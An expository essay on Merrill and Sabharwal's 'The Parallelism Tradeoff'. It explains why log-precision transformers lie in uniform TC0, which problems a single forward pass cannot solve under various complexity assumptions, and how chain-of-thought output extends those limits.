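# "The Parallelism Tradeoff": Merrill and Sabharwal on What Log-Precision Transformers Cannot Compute

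## What does the paper claim, and what background does it need?

The transformer is the neural network architecture behind nearly all large language models. It passes a sequence of n tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens at the same time. This parallelism is a large part of why developers can train transformers on so much text. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill of New York University and Ashish Sabharwal of the Allen Institute for AI asked how it limits what transformers can compute.

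The paper makes two claims, only one of which is a theorem. The theorem concerns log-precision transformers, in which every number has at most c·log n bits, where n is the input length and c is a constant. It states that a family of threshold circuits can carry out the same computation as any such transformer. The circuits have a number of gates polynomial in n and a depth that doesn't grow with n, and one simple procedure can construct the circuit for every input length. In complexity theory terms, log-precision transformers lie in uniform TC0.

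The theorem is about expressive power, meaning what the network could compute under some setting of its weights, whether or not training would find that setting. If no setting works, more training data will not help. The theorem covers only a single forward pass, which is one run from input to output. It does not cover chain of thought, in which a model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back before answering.

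The other claim, the parallelism tradeoff of the title, is a thesis that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will face similar limits. The theorem does not imply this thesis. Merrill and Sabharwal add that, because training at massive scale depends on parallelism, the tradeoff could be a weakness built into scaling, the practice of improving models by making them larger and training them on more data. They call the idea speculative and hedge their conclusion, writing that forcing a model to be highly parallel "likely sacrifices its expressiveness" and that any large language model "may suffer from a similar tradeoff".

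Merrill and Sabharwal first posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2022 under the title *Log-Precision Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, which states only the theorem. They published it in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in 2023 under its present title, which leads with the thesis.

### The transformer as the paper models it

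At every layer, position i in the sequence holds a vector hᵢ, which the paper treats simply as a short string of bits. An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. A similarity function s compares hᵢ with the vector at each position j and returns a score. The head adds the scores to get a total Zᵢ, then uses the scores as weights in an average:

aᵢ = Σⱼ (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ, where Zᵢ = Σⱼ s(hᵢ, hⱼ)

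Suppose there are three positions and the scores are 1, 1 and 2. The total is 4, so the head returns a quarter of the first vector, plus a quarter of the second, plus half of the third. A layer has a fixed number of heads. A function f takes their averages together with the old hᵢ and returns the new hᵢ. The same f applies at every position.

In a working transformer, s is the exponential of a scaled dot product, which makes the weights the usual softmax, and f combines the feedforward network, the normalisation step and the residual connection that carries the old vector forward. Merrill and Sabharwal allow s and f to be any functions on short bit strings that a machine with O(log n) bits of memory can compute. This generality makes the result stronger, because any limit on the looser model also applies to real transformers.

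All positions within a layer can be computed at the same time. Only the layers must run one after another, and their number d does not depend on the input. A 48-layer network applies 48 layers whether the input is a ten-token question or a 100,000-token document. The document takes far more computation in total, since every position is compared with every other, but no more sequential steps.

One can fairly object that letting n grow forever is unrealistic, because real inputs have a maximum length. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, reply that practical maximums keep rising, and that a fixed maximum would make every problem finite and so erase most of the distinctions worth studying. That seems right, but we can't use a theorem about growing n to predict the length at which a particular model will start to fail.

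### Why logarithmic precision

For an input of n tokens, a position with c·log n bits can store its own index or pointers to a few other positions, but not the whole input. Eleven bits can identify any of 2,048 positions, and 20 bits can identify any of about a million. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, each token takes about 15 bits, so a 2,048-token input takes roughly 30,000 bits. At that length, log precision with c = 5 gives a position 55 bits.

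The cap matters because f can be almost any function. If a head could pack the entire input into one vector without loss, f could solve the whole problem by itself, and the model would be trivially all-powerful. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) proved a version of this in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. They showed that transformers using exact rational numbers of any length can recognise every set of bit strings, even if the output of each internal function must be not much longer than its input.

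Too little precision is also a problem. A head that averages evenly over n positions gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large enough n if the number of bits is constant. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that constant precision limits the model to a weaker class of circuits that has no threshold gates, and that logarithmic precision is now the common choice.

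Hardware uses a fixed number of bits, typically no more than 64. At a million tokens, 64 bits is about 3.2·log n, so log precision with a small c covers current hardware at current input lengths. Chiang later proved in *Transformers in Uniform TC0* that softmax transformers stay inside uniform TC0 even with polynomially many bits, so the bound doesn't depend on log precision. This result can hold only for networks built from ordinary transformer arithmetic, because an arbitrary f with that many bits could again compute anything.

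### Circuits, thresholds and uniformity

A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates with no loops. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at once, so depth corresponds to running time on an idealised, fully parallel computer, as Merrill and colleagues put it.

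A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1, for some fixed k. A small circuit can use two threshold gates to check whether exactly two of four input bits are 1. One gate tests for at least two, the other tests for at most two, and an AND gate combines their outputs. On the input 1010, both threshold gates output 1, so the circuit outputs 1. On 1110, the "at most two" gate outputs 0, so the circuit outputs 0. The circuit has size three and depth two.

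A circuit that checks whether exactly 500,000 of a million bits are 1 still needs only three gates and depth two, with more wires running into the gates. To compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd, we can build one such circuit for every odd count and join them all with an OR gate. For n bits, this takes about 1.5n gates and depth three. Threshold gates therefore let a circuit count in a constant number of steps.

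TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve. If the circuits have only AND, OR and NOT gates, the class is AC0, which is strictly smaller because it contains neither parity nor majority (whether more than half the bits are 1). This is one of the few separations in the area that researchers have proved.

The remaining word to explain in the theorem is "uniform". A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Nothing so far requires the circuits in a family to be related, and without that requirement a family can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, if we number all computer programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, no algorithm can decide, from a string of n ones, whether program n ever halts. But for each particular n the answer is a plain yes or no, so there is a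 family of circuits that gives the right answers. The circuit for length n is an AND of all its inputs if program n halts, and a circuit that always outputs 0 if it does not. Each circuit is trivial, but no procedure can determine which one to use for every n. Strobl and colleagues give the general version, in which such a family "solves" any problem about strings of ones.

A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring one procedure to build the whole family under a strict resource limit. In Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, the procedure is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that receives n and prints the circuit for inputs of length n using only O(log n) bits of working memory. They later proved the result under a stricter condition, which requires a machine to check facts about individual gates in logarithmic time.

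### The classes, and whether they differ

Uniform TC0 sits at the bottom of a chain:

TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NC ⊆ P

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth O(log n). It includes TC0 because a small, logarithmic-depth tree of two-input gates can replace each threshold gate. L is the class of problems solvable with O(log n) bits of working memory. It includes NC1 because a machine with that much memory can evaluate an NC1 circuit by walking through it and remembering only the path to the current gate.

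NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of log n. It contains L because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, and parallel processors can work out which states lead to which by doubling the number of steps covered each round. P is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. NC is inside P because one processor can do the work of polynomially many by taking their tasks in turn.

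A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it using logarithmic memory. The standard example is computing a circuit's output, given a description of the circuit and its input. If a single P-complete problem had a fast parallel algorithm, every problem in P would have one, and NC would equal P. Most complexity theorists doubt that NC equals P, so they regard P-complete problems as inherently sequential, meaning that they can be solved in polynomial time but not in polylogarithmic time, even with polynomially many processors.

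Nobody has proved that any of the four inclusions in the chain is strict, or even that TC0 differs from P. If TC0 equals P, the theorem does not exclude any polynomial-time problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026, and it was still open in early December.

The date matters because AI systems settled many problems in complexity theory that autumn. Some of the results were closely related to this chain of classes, but they did not separate any classes in it. One of the results OpenAI released in October, as the theorist Lance Fortnow related in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), was a proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic-memory computation. This shows that other classes equal L, but it does not separate L from P. A proof in November showed that computing the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a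 matrix, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains this result as the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It does not separate any of the Boolean classes above.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt "not far". A week later Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), advised against expecting AI to settle the question soon. A proof of P ≠ NP would not by itself make the paper's consequences unconditional, because they depend on whether P differs from smaller classes such as L. If L ≠ P, no log-precision transformer can solve a P-complete problem in a single forward pass.

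### What was known before July 2022

In the best-known earlier result, from 2019, Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved that transformers are Turing complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation a computer can. This does not conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, because the 2019 construction uses numbers of unlimited precision and any number of intermediate outputs before the answer, and the theorem allows neither.

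The first negative results were for hard attention, a simplification in which each head puts all its weight on the single highest-scoring position. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that transformers with hard attention cannot recognise parity or check whether a string of brackets balances. His argument adapts a classical technique for proving that parity is not in AC0. Two years later Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank explained why the technique carries over by showing that every problem a hard-attention transformer can solve is in AC0.

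It is doubtful how far this applies to real transformers, because it assumes heads that can read only one position, and such heads cannot count. Real heads spread their attention across positions, and in 2022 Chiang and Cholak built a softmax transformer that recognises parity.

Merrill and colleagues studied saturated attention, which is closer to practice than hard attention and splits the weight evenly among tied top scores. If the scores are 5, 5 and 2, hard attention gives weights of 1, 0 and 0, saturated attention gives ½, ½ and 0, and softmax gives about 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Earlier work had found that the heads of several pretrained transformers, including RoBERTa and T5, come close to the saturated pattern. Saturated transformers can recognise majority, which is outside AC0, and the team confirmed in experiments that transformers can learn to do it. They also proved that saturated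 transformers with floating-point numbers stay within non-uniform TC0.

This left two gaps, which the 2022 paper closed. First, saturated attention only approximates softmax, which gives every position some weight. The new theorem holds for any attention function that respects the precision limit. Second, the old bound was non-uniform. Non-uniform TC0 contains undecidable problems like the halting example, so it is not contained in L or even P, and L ≠ P would have implied nothing about transformers. The new bound is uniform TC0, which is contained in L, so the theorem rules out P-complete problems if L ≠ P.

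## Why can a constant-depth circuit simulate a log-precision transformer?

Merrill and Sabharwal prove their theorem by replacing each operation in the transformer with a small circuit. Most operations take only a few short bit strings as input, so a circuit can compute them with a lookup table. For example, the similarity function s takes two vectors, and f takes the outputs of the heads and one vector from the previous layer. The exception is the sum in each attention head, which combines n values and needs threshold gates.

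### Short inputs fit in a lookup table

By Lemma 1 of the paper, a circuit of depth 3 with about n^c gates can compute any function of c·log n bits. With base-2 logarithms, c·log n bits can take only 2^(c·log n) = n^c different values, so the circuit can have a separate gate for each possible input.

A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute the function that adds 1 to a two-bit number and wraps around from 3 to 0. Four AND gates each recognise one of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, using NOT gates to negate bits where needed. The correct outputs are 01, 10, 11 and 00, respectively, so the first output bit is an OR of the AND gates for 01 and 10, and the second is an OR of those for 00 and 10. On any input, exactly one AND gate outputs 1. Any OR gates connected to it also output 1, and the others output 0, which gives the correct result.

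This works however complicated the function is, but the tables get big. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, each value has 20 bits, so a function of one value needs about a million table entries. The function s takes two values, or 40 bits, and needs about 10^12 entries. In a layer with 12 heads, f takes 13 values, or 260 bits, and needs about 10^78 entries, which is far too many to build. But for a fixed number of heads, these sizes are all polynomial in n (here n^2, n^4 and n^26), which is all TC0 requires of circuit size.

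With much more precision, even a table for one value would be too large. If each value had (log n)^2 bits, the table would have n^(log n) entries, which grows faster than any polynomial.

### Adding n numbers

A lookup table for the sum in an attention head would be too large. In the example, the 1,024 values total 20,480 bits, so the table would need 2^20,480 entries. No other constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates (an AC0 circuit) can compute the sum either. A circuit that could add n bits could also decide majority by comparing the total with n/2, and majority is outside AC0.

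Threshold gates can add n integers in constant depth, provided the integers have polynomially many bits. The standard method first counts the 1s in every column at once. To add 3, 1 and 3, which are 11, 01 and 11 in binary, the circuit counts three 1s in the units column and two in the twos column, and 3 + 2·2 = 7. With n integers, each column count has about log n bits, so the circuit can rearrange the counts into about log n integers with the same total. AND, OR and NOT gates can add that many integers in constant depth.

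The values in a transformer are floating-point numbers, though, not integers. A p-bit float has p/2 bits for a mantissa m and p/2 bits for an exponent e, and its value is m·2^e. To add floats exactly, the circuit first turns each one into an integer by shifting m left by a number of places that depends on e. In general, this could produce very large integers, because an exponent with few bits can require a very long shift.

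Log precision limits how far each float must be shifted. The exponent has (c/2)·log n bits, so its magnitude is at most 2^((c/2)·log n) = n^(c/2). Allowing for negative exponents, no shift is longer than 2·n^(c/2) places. In the example, this limit is 2,048 places, so each float becomes an integer of at most about 2,060 bits. The circuit adds the 1,024 integers exactly and then keeps only the leading 10 bits of the total, which changes the total by at most about 0.4%.

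The proof assumes that the sum stays exact until it is rounded once at the end. As Chiang (2024) notes in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues argue that a model of a transformer should round after every addition. The sum would then depend on the order of the additions, a case this proof does not cover.

### From one layer to the whole network

To simulate one layer, the circuit carries out five steps. Here d⊕ is the depth of the addition circuit, which is a constant.

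| Step | Depth |
|---|---|
| Compute the score s(hᵢ, hⱼ) for every pair of positions | 3 |
| Add the scores to get each total Zᵢ | d⊕ |
| Compute every weighted vector (s(hᵢ, hⱼ) / Zᵢ) · hⱼ | 3 |
| Add the weighted vectors to get each average aᵢ | d⊕ |
| Apply f at every position | 3 |

One layer therefore has depth 9 + 2d⊕. The circuit handles all positions and all heads side by side, so having more of them makes it wider but no deeper. At the start, one more lookup table of depth 3 turns each token and its position into the first vector. For a transformer with d layers, the total depth is

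3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

This is Theorem 1. For 96 layers the formula gives 867 + 192·d⊕. Merrill and Sabharwal don't work out d⊕, but if it were 10, the depth would be 2,787. The input length n does not appear in the formula, so the depth is the same for ten tokens and for a million, and only the circuit's size grows. In the running example, each head scores about a million pairs of positions, and each pair needs its own table of 10^12 entries, so scoring alone takes about 10^18 gates per head.

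### A small machine can print the circuit

Theorem 1 shows only that a suitable circuit exists for each n, which is the non-uniform version of the result. Theorem 2 adds that a Turing machine with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit when given n. The circuit is much too large to store in that memory, so the machine has to print each gate and then erase it from memory.

Lemma 2 shows how to print a lookup table this way. The machine counts through all n^c possible inputs and prints an AND gate for each. It stores only the current input, which takes 20 bits if there are a million inputs. Then, for each output bit, it counts through the inputs again, computes the function on each, and prints a connection to the matching AND gate whenever that bit of the result is 1.

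The machine has to compute s and f itself to fill in their tables, and it has very little memory. The paper's definition of log precision therefore limits the memory that s and f may use, in addition to the length of their inputs and outputs. Theorem 1 holds without the memory limit.

The machine also has to connect each table to gates it printed earlier. It pads all tables of the same type to the same size with unused gates, so it can calculate the index of any earlier output gate instead of looking it up. It needs to store only n, the current layer, the current position and some counters.

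### A transformer can also run a circuit

Theorem 3 is a partial converse. For every d, a single transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d. The transformer takes as input a description of the circuit, followed by the circuit's input bits.

Take the circuit for "x₁ or not x₂". Its description is

`X X <= 0 &1 >= 10 & &11`

Each X stands for an input bit. The part `<= 0 &1` is a NOT gate, which outputs 1 when at most zero of its arguments are 1. Its one argument is the pointer `&1`. The number of 1s after the & is the number of the item it points to, counting from 0, so `&1` means x₂. The final gate, `>= 10 & &11`, is an OR. The string `10` has two digits because the gate has two arguments, and one of them is a 1 because the threshold is one. The pointers lead to x₁ and to the NOT gate. (The paper prints a second 0 in the NOT gate, which its own grammar does not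 allow.)

Suppose both input bits are 0, and the transformer has found that the NOT gate outputs 1. It needs two layers to evaluate the OR gate. In the first, each pointer token attends to the item it points to and copies its value, so the two pointers hold 0 and 1. In the second, the `>=` token averages the values of its own pointers and gets ½. Earlier layers have already divided the threshold by the number of arguments, which also gives ½. Subtracting this from the average leaves 0, which isn't negative, so the gate outputs 1. If x₂ had been 1, the average would have been 0 and the difference −½, so the gate would have output 0. The transformer evaluates all gates at the same depth together, so it needs two layers per level of the circuit.

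Merrill and Sabharwal connect this to instruction following by treating the circuit as the instruction. The theorem shows that a single set of weights can carry out every instruction of this form up to a given depth, using simple position encodings and saturated attention. They set the weights by hand, so the result doesn't show whether training would produce them, and it doesn't directly apply to instructions in English. The instructions can also be extremely long. The parity circuit described earlier takes about half a billion symbols in this notation for a 1,000-bit input.

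The same construction leads to what the paper calls advice transformers, which receive an extra string of polynomial length that may depend on the input's length but not its content. If the string describes the right circuit, the transformer can solve any problem in non-uniform TC0, including undecidable ones like the halting example. The transformer's own steps are still computable in the undecidable cases, because the answer is already in the advice, which no algorithm could write for every input length.

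### Stronger versions of the upper bound

*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) tightened the uniformity condition from logspace to DLOGTIME. A machine with logarithmic memory can run for polynomially many steps. Under DLOGTIME uniformity, a machine must answer a question such as "what type is gate i?" or "does gate i feed into gate j?" in only O(log n) steps, which is barely enough time to read the gate numbers.

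Merrill and Sabharwal gave every component of the transformer a block of gates of the same size, a power of two, so that the machine can find a gate's block without doing any division. For example, if blocks have 1,024 gates, gate 5,000 is 1001110001000 in binary. The last ten digits give its place within the block (904), and the remaining digits, 100, give the block number (4). This version of the theorem assumes the usual transformer components, whereas the earlier one allowed almost any s and f.

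In 1990 Barrington, Immerman and Straubing proved that DLOGTIME-uniform TC0, the stricter bound, contains exactly the problems that first-order logic can express once it has a majority quantifier, meaning "for at least half of the positions". Every log-precision transformer that gives yes-or-no answers is therefore equivalent to a single sentence of this logic that works for inputs of every length. For example, the sentence "at least half of the positions hold a, at least half hold b, and no b comes before an a" is true of exactly the strings that consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

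Strobl (2023) extended the logarithmic-memory version to saturated attention, also called average-hard attention, in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*. The original theorem does not directly cover this case because it defines each score as depending on only two positions, whereas the weights in a saturated head depend on the highest score over all positions. Strobl's circuit finds the maximum score, sets to zero every vector with a lower score, adds up the remaining vectors and divides by their number. Each step takes constant depth.

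Chiang's bound for polynomial precision needed a different proof because the lookup tables would be too large. If each value has n bits, a table for a function of one value has 2^n entries, or about 10^308 for n = 1,024. The method for adding floats also fails, since an exponent with polynomially many bits can require a shift of exponentially many places.

Chiang instead relies on the ability of TC0 circuits to add, multiply and divide integers with polynomially many bits, and to multiply n of them together. Softmax also requires exponentials, which the circuit approximates by adding the first terms of the Taylor series 1 + r + r²/2 + …. The number of terms needed grows only in proportion to the number of bits. To add floats, the circuit groups them into blocks with similar exponents and adds each block exactly. The blocks differ so much in magnitude that the largest block total almost always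 determines the rounded answer. When that total lies exactly halfway between two floats, the sign of the next largest total determines which way to round.

Chiang also shows that saturated transformers with rational weights and no layer normalisation stay in uniform TC0 even if they never round. This makes it hard to argue that rounding causes the limit.

The weights still can't be arbitrary real numbers. In *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026) construct a transformer that solves an undecidable problem by storing Chaitin's Ω, an uncomputable number, in its weights. Ω is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, and the transformer accepts a string of bits if the fraction of 1s is below Ω.

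Even these transformers have limits, and the proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It uses the VC dimension of a family of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Dooley and colleagues show that the VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer with adjustable weights grows no faster than n^4, where n is the input length. The VC dimension of all functions over six symbols that depend only on how often each symbol occurs grows like n^5, so for long enough inputs the transformer cannot compute some of these functions. The proof does not identify a specific function that the transformer cannot compute, and the functions it rules out may not be computable at all.

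### Is the bound tight?

The upper bound of uniform TC0 would be tight if log-precision transformers could solve every problem in that class. Theorem 3 doesn't establish this, because the transformer in the theorem receives the circuit as part of its input. In their paper on logic, Merrill and Sabharwal wrote that they believed the bound was not tight. They conjectured that sentences with quantifiers nested at most two deep are enough to describe any transformer, while the logic allows nesting to any fixed depth.

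In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) make the related conjecture that transformers with about log n bits per position cannot solve some problems in TC0, unless the "size hierarchy" of TC0 collapses. A collapse would mean that circuits of some fixed polynomial size could solve every problem in the class. Their reasoning is that attention compares every pair of positions, so the work a transformer can do in parallel grows like n^2, while a TC0 circuit may have n^3 gates, or n^100. They also show that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 when the input comes with polynomially many blank tokens, which suggests that ordinary transformers are limited by their working space.

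I find the n^2 argument persuasive, but a proof may be far off.

Nobody has shown that larger polynomials let TC0 circuits solve more problems. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that if someone proved that transformers without masking (where every position can attend to every other) cannot solve some problem, the proof would also imply new limits on a class of constant-depth circuits. They say that would be a technical breakthrough.

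For now, if a problem is in TC0, we can conclude only that the theorem does not rule out a transformer solving it. Parity is in TC0, and a softmax transformer with hand-built weights can recognise it. But when Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on parity for *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, the models failed to fit even their training data.

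## Which problems lie beyond the bound, and does step-by-step output lift it?

Nobody has proved that TC0 differs from P, so for most problems of interest, Merrill and Sabharwal can't show outright that a transformer fails. They rely instead on complete problems, the hardest in their class. If a transformer could solve a P-complete problem in one forward pass, every problem in P would be far easier than complexity theorists expect.

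### The P-completeness argument

Horn-satisfiability is a good example. A Horn formula contains facts ("x is true"), rules ("if x and y are true, then g is true") and prohibitions ("h is not true"). The problem is to decide whether all of them can hold at once. The obvious method starts from the facts, applies rules until nothing new follows, and then checks the prohibitions. A rule may depend on the conclusion of an earlier rule, so the method can take as many steps as there are variables.

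Horn-satisfiability is P-complete because a Horn formula can describe the evaluation of a circuit. Take a circuit with inputs x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0, a gate g that computes "x and y", and an output gate h that computes "g or z". The formula is:

- x
- y
- if x and y, then g
- if g, then h
- if z, then h
- not h

The facts make g true, g implies h, and the last line requires h to be false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, which means the circuit outputs 1. If y were 0, we would drop the second line. Making x true and everything else false would then satisfy the formula, and the circuit would output 0. To handle NOT gates, we use two variables per wire, one for "this wire is 1" and one for "this wire is 0".

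The argument against transformers has four steps:

1. Suppose a log-precision transformer solves Horn-satisfiability in one forward pass, for inputs of every length. By the theorem, Horn-satisfiability is in uniform TC0, and so in L.
2. Take any other problem in P. Because Horn-satisfiability is P-complete, a machine with logarithmic memory can translate each instance of that problem into a Horn formula with the same answer.
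3. A machine with logarithmic memory can run the translation and then solve the formula. It has no room to store the formula, so it recomputes each symbol whenever it needs it.
4. Every problem in P is therefore in L, and L = P.

So if L ≠ P, no such transformer exists. Merrill and Sabharwal make this assumption in their abstract, but in their footnotes they assume only that uniform TC0 differs from P. This gives a stronger result, since TC0 could differ from P even if L = P, but it requires a simpler translation, one that a TC0 circuit can carry out. The translation above is simple enough, because each gate becomes a few lines that depend on that gate alone. For other problems, we have to check that the translation is simple enough. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo note in *A Compendium of Problems Complete for P* that researchers originally proved many of the listed problems complete using logarithmic-memory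 translations, and that in most cases NC1 translations also work.

The evidence for either assumption is mostly that algorithm designers have long tried and failed to find a fast parallel algorithm for any P-complete problem, as Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) explain in *Limits to Parallel Computation*.

### What each exclusion assumes

The table sorts the paper's list by the assumption each problem needs, from strongest to weakest. The first two rows add easier problems that matter later in this section.

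| Problem | A single forward pass cannot solve it if |
|---|---|
| Tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Undirected graph connectivity; Ax = b | TC0 ≠ L |
| Horn-satisfiability; universal context-free recognition; Ax = b with x ≥ 0 | TC0 ≠ P |
| Propositional satisfiability (SAT) | TC0 ≠ NP |
| The permanent of a matrix | no assumption needed, for standard transformer components |
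| General planning | no assumption needed |

In universal context-free recognition, the input is a grammar and a string, and the task is to decide whether the grammar generates the string. If the grammar is fixed in advance, the problem is in NC, so excluding the universal problem doesn't rule out transformers parsing a particular context-free language.

The paper's entry for linear equalities omits a condition. Merrill and Sabharwal describe the problem as finding x such that Ax = b, and cite Greenlaw and colleagues for its P-completeness, but the entry in their compendium also requires every component of x to be at least zero. The equations x + y = 1 and x − y = 3, for example, have the solution x = 2, y = −1, but no non-negative solution. The proof of P-completeness depends on the condition, because it turns an inequality such as u ≤ w into the equation u + s = w, and the two are equivalent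 only if s cannot be negative. Without the condition, we can solve the equations by ordinary elimination. Fast parallel algorithms for solving them have existed since around 1980, so plain Ax = b is not P-complete unless NC = P.

A transformer probably still can't solve plain linear equations in one pass, though. Linear equations can express whether a path joins nodes s and t in an undirected graph. Suppose one unit of current enters at s and leaves at t. Each edge has a variable for the current along it, and each node has an equation that makes the current in equal the current out. These equations have a solution exactly when a path exists, so a transformer that could solve Ax = b in one pass would put graph connectivity in TC0. Connectivity is complete for L, so TC0 would equal L.

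The permanent is defined like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. The original paper rules out computing it with a log-precision transformer, on the assumption that logspace-uniform TC0 does not contain #P, a class of counting problems. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved a stricter DLOGTIME bound, which makes that assumption unnecessary. Allender (1999) showed in *The permanent requires large uniform threshold circuits* that uniform constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size cannot compute the permanent. Koiran and Perifel confirm that this result is for DLOGTIME uniformity, and they extend it to circuits whose depth grows more slowly than log log n. Combined with the DLOGTIME bound, Allender's theorem shows unconditionally that no log-precision transformer built from standard components can compute the permanent in a single pass.

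The looser bound, L, is enough to rule out general planning. In general planning, we have a starting state, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects, and we ask whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal. The shortest plan can be exponentially long. The problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomially much memory. The space hierarchy theorem, from 1965, proves that L is strictly smaller than PSPACE. Since every problem that log-precision transformers can solve is in L, they cannot solve general planning. Restricted kinds of planning can be much easier, and this argument doesn't cover them.

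### What the exclusions leave open

Merrill and Sabharwal concede that these results are asymptotic, so a transformer may solve any of the problems easily when n is small. They also note that the results concern exact solutions but often extend to approximate ones where approximation is provably hard too.

Being right on most inputs differs from approximation and is closer to what benchmarks measure. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) points out that even on an inherently serial task, a shallow circuit can succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. Suppose almost every formula in a Horn-satisfiability test set has a prohibition that directly contradicts a fact. A model that looks only for such contradictions would score close to 100%, although the general problem is P-complete. To predict low accuracy, we need to know that the typical input is hard. *Ceiling of a Task* calls a task "average-case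 serial" if every constant-depth method fails on at least some fixed fraction of inputs, and "maximally serial" if no such method does noticeably better than guessing.

The restriction to a single forward pass matters most for current systems, which read their own earlier output.

### Writing intermediate tokens

Within one forward pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. When a model writes a token and reads it back, the lower layers can use a result from the top layer. A 48-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply 48,000 layers in sequence. In the Horn example, the model could write x, y, g and h in turn. At each step, a constant-depth circuit can find a rule whose conditions the model has already written, which is all the step requires.

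*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses circuit depth to measure how much serial computation a task needs. On this view, tasks that need a lot should require a chain of thought.

How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Let CoT(t(n)) be the class of problems that transformers can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens, and TIME(t(n)) the class that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. For t(n) of at least n, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that, ignoring logarithmic factors in the upper bound,

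TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

For the lower bound, the transformer simulates a Turing machine and writes one token for each step. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape, so it must work out which symbol the machine is now reading. It adds up the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol written at that step.

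The search is difficult because attention computes averages, so the transformer represents a machine's position 3 as 3/10 at step 10 but as 3/20 at step 20. To make these match, it also keeps 1/10 or 1/20 and applies layer normalisation to the vector (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) at step 10 or (3/20, 1/20, −3/20, −1/20) at step 20. Both become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the layer-norm hash. It requires a slight generalisation of standard layer normalisation, and the construction also assumes saturated attention. The upper bounds hold without these assumptions.

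With logarithmically many tokens, transformers stay within L, because a machine with logarithmic memory can store a chain that short and recompute everything else. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a tighter bound, TC0 itself, so a chain this short does not lift the bound. There are only polynomially many possible chains of logarithmic length, and a circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written.

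A transformer that writes a linear number of tokens can recognise every regular language, meaning every set of strings recognised by a machine with a fixed number of states. It writes the machine's state after each input symbol. It can track five shuffled objects this way, which a single pass cannot do unless TC0 = NC1. A quadratic number of tokens is enough to decide connectivity in directed graphs.

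With polynomially many tokens, the lower and upper bounds in the formula both become polynomial time, so transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. These include Horn-satisfiability and the other P-complete problems in the table. Transformers still cannot solve SAT if P ≠ NP, or planning if P ≠ PSPACE. Nobody has proved that P ≠ PSPACE, so the exclusion of planning, which was unconditional for one pass, becomes conditional.

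The limit on computing the permanent also becomes conditional. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) applies this to pairs of counting questions about the same diagrams. A polynomial-length chain of thought can answer the questions that reduce to a determinant, but it can answer their #P-complete counterparts only if polynomial-size circuits can solve every problem in #P.

In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran prove, without any unproved assumption, that transformers can solve more problems with longer chains of thought. For any ε > 0 and any reasonable r(n) of at least n, they can solve strictly more problems with r(n)^(1+ε) tokens than with r(n). For example, they can solve more with n^1.01 tokens than with n.

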